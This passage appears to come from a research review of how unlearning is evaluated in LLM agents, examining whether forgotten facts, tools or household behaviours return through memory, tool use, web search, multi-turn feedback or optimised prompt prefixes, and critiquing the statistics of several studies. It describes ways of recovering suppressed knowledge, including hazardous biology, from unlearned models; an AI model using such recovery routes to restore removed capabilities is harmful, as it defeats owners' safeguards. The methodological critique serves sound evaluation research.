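A reference agent that never learned the behaviour is even harder to build if the behaviour comes from pretraining. GPT-4o mini learned what a microwave does before it was given any household tasks. Removing that knowledge would mean finding every text it came from, and a model trained on the remaining text would differ in many other ways. Leaving heating tasks out of the prompts isn't enough, because the agent would still put an egg in the microwave when asked. If that agent served as the reference, an agent that had unlearned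 nothing would pass.

For this kind of target, the agent also shouldn't imitate a newcomer. An owner who wants a coding agent to stop writing malware wants it to refuse, and a fresh copy of the same model might write the malware on request. Here the recurrence rate and the success rate on retained tasks are the right measures, and the evaluator shouldn't claim that the agent behaves as if it had never learned the behaviour.

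Where resemblance does matter, researchers can first teach the agent something it can't have learned in pretraining, such as facts about the fictitious authors in Lin and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark's design includes a reference agent that has only the retained data but is otherwise built under the same conditions. Shi and Wang could similarly train several copies of their household agent without the trajectories to be forgotten. They should train more than one because agents trained on the same data with different random seeds will also behave differently, and the unlearned agent only needs to be as close to the copies as they are to each other. A method that removes something taught this way may still fail on a habit from pretraining, which the model could have picked up from thousands of texts.

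A test can sometimes show that an agent differs from one that never learned the behaviour, even without such an agent for comparison. In one part of BEMULA, the user gives the agent a new fact of the same kind as the forgotten one, such as a new home address, and then asks about it. An agent that had never heard the old address would easily learn the new one, but an agent that blocks everything to do with addresses will fail.

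## Can the behaviour return through memory, tools or further conversation?

Suppose the household robot stays out of cabinet 6 in a hundred test runs. A week later, it opens the cabinet after it reads an old note about mugs in its memory, looks up a floor plan, or hears a guest tell it to search again. The test result was correct, but it applied only to the robot without any of these inputs.

To measure whether a behaviour returns through memory, tools or further conversation, an evaluator has to test the same agent with each route closed and then open. Most published tests of this kind score only answers to questions. The exceptions are a study on making agents forget tools, which scores tasks that depend on a tool, and two question-answering studies that also count tool calls. None of these tests measures whether a forgotten sequence of household actions comes back.

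### Backflow between memory and weights

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, describe a loop they call backflow. If the owner removes a fact only from the weights, the agent can retrieve it from memory. If the owner removes it only from memory, the model can produce it from its weights, and the agent may save that output as a new memory.

The method changes both the agent's memory and the model's weights, starting with memory so that the later training doesn't use retrieved copies of the target. It blocks the target entries, follows links to the summaries made from them, and deletes any summaries with no other source. It then trains the model to be as uncertain about the forgotten questions as a model with random weights.

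They tested this on medical exam questions with an eight-billion-parameter model. Accuracy from memory on 100 forgotten questions fell from 78% to 14%, while accuracy on retained questions rose from 54% to 56%. In a separate test, the agent stored some entries, used them and then received a request to delete them. The share of queries that retrieved these entries fell from 100% to 0%.

That 0% confirms the deletion but doesn't measure backflow. The block list contains the identifiers of deleted entries, so a new entry about the same fact wouldn't be on it. To measure backflow, an evaluator would have to let the agent work for several sessions after the deletion, then search its new entries for the fact. The search should also cover summaries that survived because they had another source, since they may still mention the fact. Wang and colleagues require that the agent not write the target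 back into memory, but their main results don't include a count of entries that do so. They demonstrate backflow only in a case study in the supplement.

Their comparison of the two halves of the method gives little sign of it:

| What the owner changed | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% |
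| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% |

Cleaning the memory as well as the weights lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The effect was clearer on a test that uses the model's errors to infer whether a question was in its training data. The test score was 0.583 with only the weights changed and 0.552 with both changed, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

The table also suggests that the method overshot. The original model did about as well on unseen questions as on the forgotten ones, so a model never exposed to the forgotten questions would probably get about 90% of them right, well above 73%.

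### When memory changes the ranking

Lin and colleagues define forgetting by the agent's weakest point. Their measure is the highest expected recovery over all the conditions $c$ (such as having memory or search) and permitted ways of asking $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{Rec}_f=\sup_{c,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[S_f(x;c,\alpha)\big],$$

where $S_f$ is how much of the forgotten answer the agent reveals on question $x$. The table gives the word overlap with the forgotten answers, in percent, for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column applies the definition to these four conditions.

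| Unlearning method | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 | 22.0 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 27.5 |

All three methods make the forgotten answers less likely. Gradient difference also trains on retained answers, while KL minimisation keeps predictions on retained questions close to the original model's. KL minimisation looks best when the model is tested alone but worst in the full agent, so an owner who didn't test the agent would choose the wrong method.

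The low scores with search are not good evidence of forgetting. After unlearning with gradient difference, the agent gave empty answers to 58% of the questions it was meant to forget, and an empty answer scores 0, the same as perfect forgetting. Its other answers averaged about 9.8. It scored only 5.3 with search on retained questions, so it had mostly stopped answering.

Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore forgotten answers, but it's unclear whether their memory contained any. They say they built it from the author profiles, but according to the caption of their overview figure, the memory and search stores never held the forgotten facts. The scores fit the caption better. Across both models and all three methods, memory raised the average score by 21.9 points on retained questions but only 4.0 on forgotten ones. Retrieved sentences about other authors could have caused the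 smaller rise by making the answers sound more like the reference answers. They tested the original model only without memory, so there is no baseline to check this against.

### Forgetting how to use a tool

An owner may want an agent to stop using a tool altogether, for example an insecure interface to patient records. Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, took a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned 495 tools and made it forget 20% of them. Their method, ToolDelete, trains the model to respond to requests for these tools as it did before it learned any. The scores show how well each model did tasks that depend on a tool:

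| Model | Forgotten tools | Retained tools | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.7 | 73.1 | 24.1 |
| Corrupted example in the prompt | 58.3 | 74.8 | 7.3 |
| Retrained without the tools | 38.5 | 71.8 | 21.3 |
| ToolDelete with DPO | 28.7 | 75.1 | 23.1 |

This result comes closer than the others to testing actions. The retrained model scored 38.5 on tools it had never learned, presumably because skill with other tools carries over. Cheng and Amiri write that an unlearned model should ideally behave as if it had never learned the tools, which would make 38.5 the target, but they count ToolDelete's lower score as an improvement. They may be right for an insecure tool, since the owner doesn't want it used at all.

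A low score doesn't show that the model has stopped calling the tool. Cheng and Amiri treat a failed call as a sign of forgetting, but a call with one wrong detail could still send patient data to an insecure service. The evaluator should count attempted calls separately.

Cheng and Amiri also test whether traces of a tool remain, using new requests written by GPT-4 so that the test covers more than the training examples. The test was meant to give 1% false alarms, but it detected the deleted tools 14% of the time after ToolDelete and 15% of the time in the retrained model. Since the retrained model had never learned these tools, its 15% must be false alarms. ToolDelete's 14% is therefore no evidence that traces remain, although it would have looked like evidence without the retrained model for comparison. Cheng and Amiri leave the problem of preventing a model from relearning a deleted tool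 to future work.

### Looking up what the model forgot

An agent can also forget a fact and then use a tool to find it. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* considers a company that unlearns a fact and releases the model, and a second company that adds web search. The table shows how much of the reference answers the agent reproduced for facts about public figures and the Harry Potter books, before and after unlearning with NPO:

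| Test and model | Original, alone | Unlearned, alone | Original, with tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures, Qwen 4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| Books, Qwen 4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| Books, Qwen 7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |

On public figures, tools raised the unlearned model's score by 24 points, but they also raised the original model's by 17, so the share of the unlearning effect that remains is a more informative measure. Unlearning lowered the score by 13.1 points without tools and by 6.0 with them, so a little under half of the effect remained. On the books, the share was about the same for the smaller model but only a quarter for the larger one.

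Even with tools, the smaller model scored 13.5 points lower after unlearning on the book questions it was meant to forget. But it also scored 11.1 points lower on the ones it was meant to retain, so it may have become worse at using what it found rather than forgetting the material.

A second round of training lowered the scores with tools to 47.5 for public figures and 15.8 for the books with the smaller model. This round penalises the agent most for revealing the answer, but also for searching for the target without revealing it. The researchers also measured how often the agent called any tool when asked a forgotten question. This rate generally rose after the first round of unlearning and fell after the second. The measure is crude because it doesn't separate searches for the target from other calls. A rise isn't necessarily bad, since an agent that no longer knows an answer has good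 reason to look it up.

Whether a successful search counts as failed unlearning depends on what the owner wants, since an agent that was never exposed to the facts would also find them through web search. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* limits its claim to cases where the model must not disclose the target, wherever the information comes from. Likewise, the robot should stay out of the cabinet with the loose door even if a floor plan shows that the mugs are there.

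### A second answer after feedback

People often ask a chatbot to try again, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested how unlearned models respond. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, then got a second chance. In one condition, the researchers asked the model to reconsider even when its first answer was right. In another, they told it when its answer was wrong and removed that option.

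These are the percentages of correct answers for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The RMU method scrambles the model's internal representation of the forgotten topic. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong at first.

| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | Wrong option removed, all questions | Wrong option removed, first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 83.1 | 48.9 |
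| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 70.2 | 60.3 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 53.8 | 36.8 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

RMU's score doubled when the wrong option it had chosen was removed, but almost all of that increase comes from the hint. A model that knew nothing would also go from 25% to 50%, because it would guess correctly on a third of the questions it had missed. The same applies if the researchers only tell the model that it was wrong and it picks a different option. NPO's 60.3% is far above the 33.3% expected from guessing, so that model retained some knowledge.

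The request to reconsider gives even better evidence because it contains no hint. The NPO model changed 26% of its answers and its accuracy rose by 22.9 points, so at least 88% of the changes went from wrong to right. Random changes would have resulted in much lower accuracy.

In a second experiment, the models answered several questions in a conversation, with feedback after each answer, before getting the test question. The NPO model's accuracy rose from 25.3% to 31.3% after multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and to 31.8% after questions about sociology. Unlearning had also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 57.4% to 27.7%, and the sociology conversation raised that score to 35.8%. Pan and Wang interpret such increases as a return of forgotten knowledge, but the conversation may instead have helped a damaged model answer multiple-choice questions of any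 kind.

Nine of the hazardous-biology scores in this experiment are exactly 24.67%, across two families of models and all three kinds of unlearning. These models most likely chose the same letter every time, whatever the question. The RMU model scored 24.67% after a conversation about hazardous biology, and its general knowledge score also fell, from 55.2% to 23.0%. Pan and Wang likewise suspect that RMU's apparent robustness reflects rigid behaviour rather than deeper erasure. Reporting how often a model chooses each letter would show whether this happened.

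All of these results concern answers. A comparable test for the robot would be to tell it to look again after a failed search, without telling it where, and count how often it then opens cabinet 6. A never-exposed robot would need the same message, because any robot that searches longer has more chances to open the cabinet.

### Tests that teach the model

A test can make unlearning look like a failure by giving the model the information it was meant to forget. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for chat models. On the UK AI Security Institute's website, Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests "may both overstate and understate unlearning success".

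In one common test, researchers briefly train the unlearned model on retained data and check whether the forgotten knowledge returns. If it does, they usually infer that the model still had it. Feng and colleagues checked this inference with a model released before a benchmark about fictitious authors existed, so the model couldn't have known anything about them. After training on some of the benchmark's questions, it did significantly better on others, although these were supposed to concern different people. The benchmark evidently contains patterns that help a model guess. Scores can therefore rise after retraining even if the model had no knowledge left to recover.

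Another test puts a specially optimised text in front of every question. Feng and colleagues estimate that a text of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to store the answers that such a text produced on a set of nearly 1,300 questions. But earlier researchers had optimised their text on fewer than ten questions, so it probably didn't contain answers to the rest. Feng and colleagues also found a text that raised accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8% in a model that had never undergone unlearning. An increase of this kind therefore doesn't prove that a test has uncovered suppressed knowledge.

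The answer format also affects the result. With one such text, accuracy was 53.9% when the model chose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer. In another test, which method looked better at forgetting depended on the format. A test can overstate forgetting if it uses a format in which the model happens to do badly, and understate it if it supplies the answers.

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. They suggest that researchers set a fixed "injection budget" to limit how much a test may add, and report it with their results. The second, downstream task awareness, is that a test should reflect how people will use the model. Researchers would report a table of results across several forms of question and answer instead of a single score. For an agent, the table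 should also include its actions, with memory and tools on and off.

### Feedback between attempts

Feng and colleagues didn't test agents, but repeated attempts at unlearning can also inject information. In a knowledge test, the injected information tends to make the forgotten fact reappear, which lowers the score. In the five attempts that Ye and colleagues allow, it can instead raise the score by helping the agent avoid the target.

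How much earlier attempts help the agent depends on the feedback it receives. Each pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, so the agent has at most four bits from verdicts before its fifth attempt. Singling out one of 50 equally likely places takes about 5.6 bits, so the agent couldn't work out which place to avoid from the verdicts alone. If a revised prompt names cabinet 6, the agent can learn this from a single sentence. Naming the target is legitimate if it is part of the method, as it is with unlearning prompts. But when the owner retests the accepted prompt, the agent should have that prompt and nothing else from the earlier attempts.

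Memory can carry information from one attempt to the next even if nobody gives feedback. If the robot opens cabinet 6 on the first attempt, it saves that run with its rewards. On later attempts, it may open the cabinet again because the test put it back in memory, or avoid it because it remembers a low reward. Restoring the same clean memory before each attempt prevents both.

When the owner wants to know how the agent copes with memory, tools or feedback, the evaluator can't remove them. A never-exposed agent can then show how much of the behaviour comes from the new information. If $q$ is the recurrence rate with a route open or closed, the part that the new information doesn't explain is

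$$(q^{\text{un}}_{\text{open}}-q^{\text{un}}_{\text{closed}})-(q^{\text{new}}_{\text{open}}-q^{\text{new}}_{\text{closed}}),$$

where "un" stands for the unlearned agent and "new" for the never-exposed one. Suppose a floor plan raises the unlearned robot's rate of opening cabinet 6 from 2% to 30%, and a never-exposed robot's from 2% to 25%. Only five of the 28 points then suggest that something survived the unlearning. An owner who is worried about the loose door still has a robot that opens it in 30% of runs.
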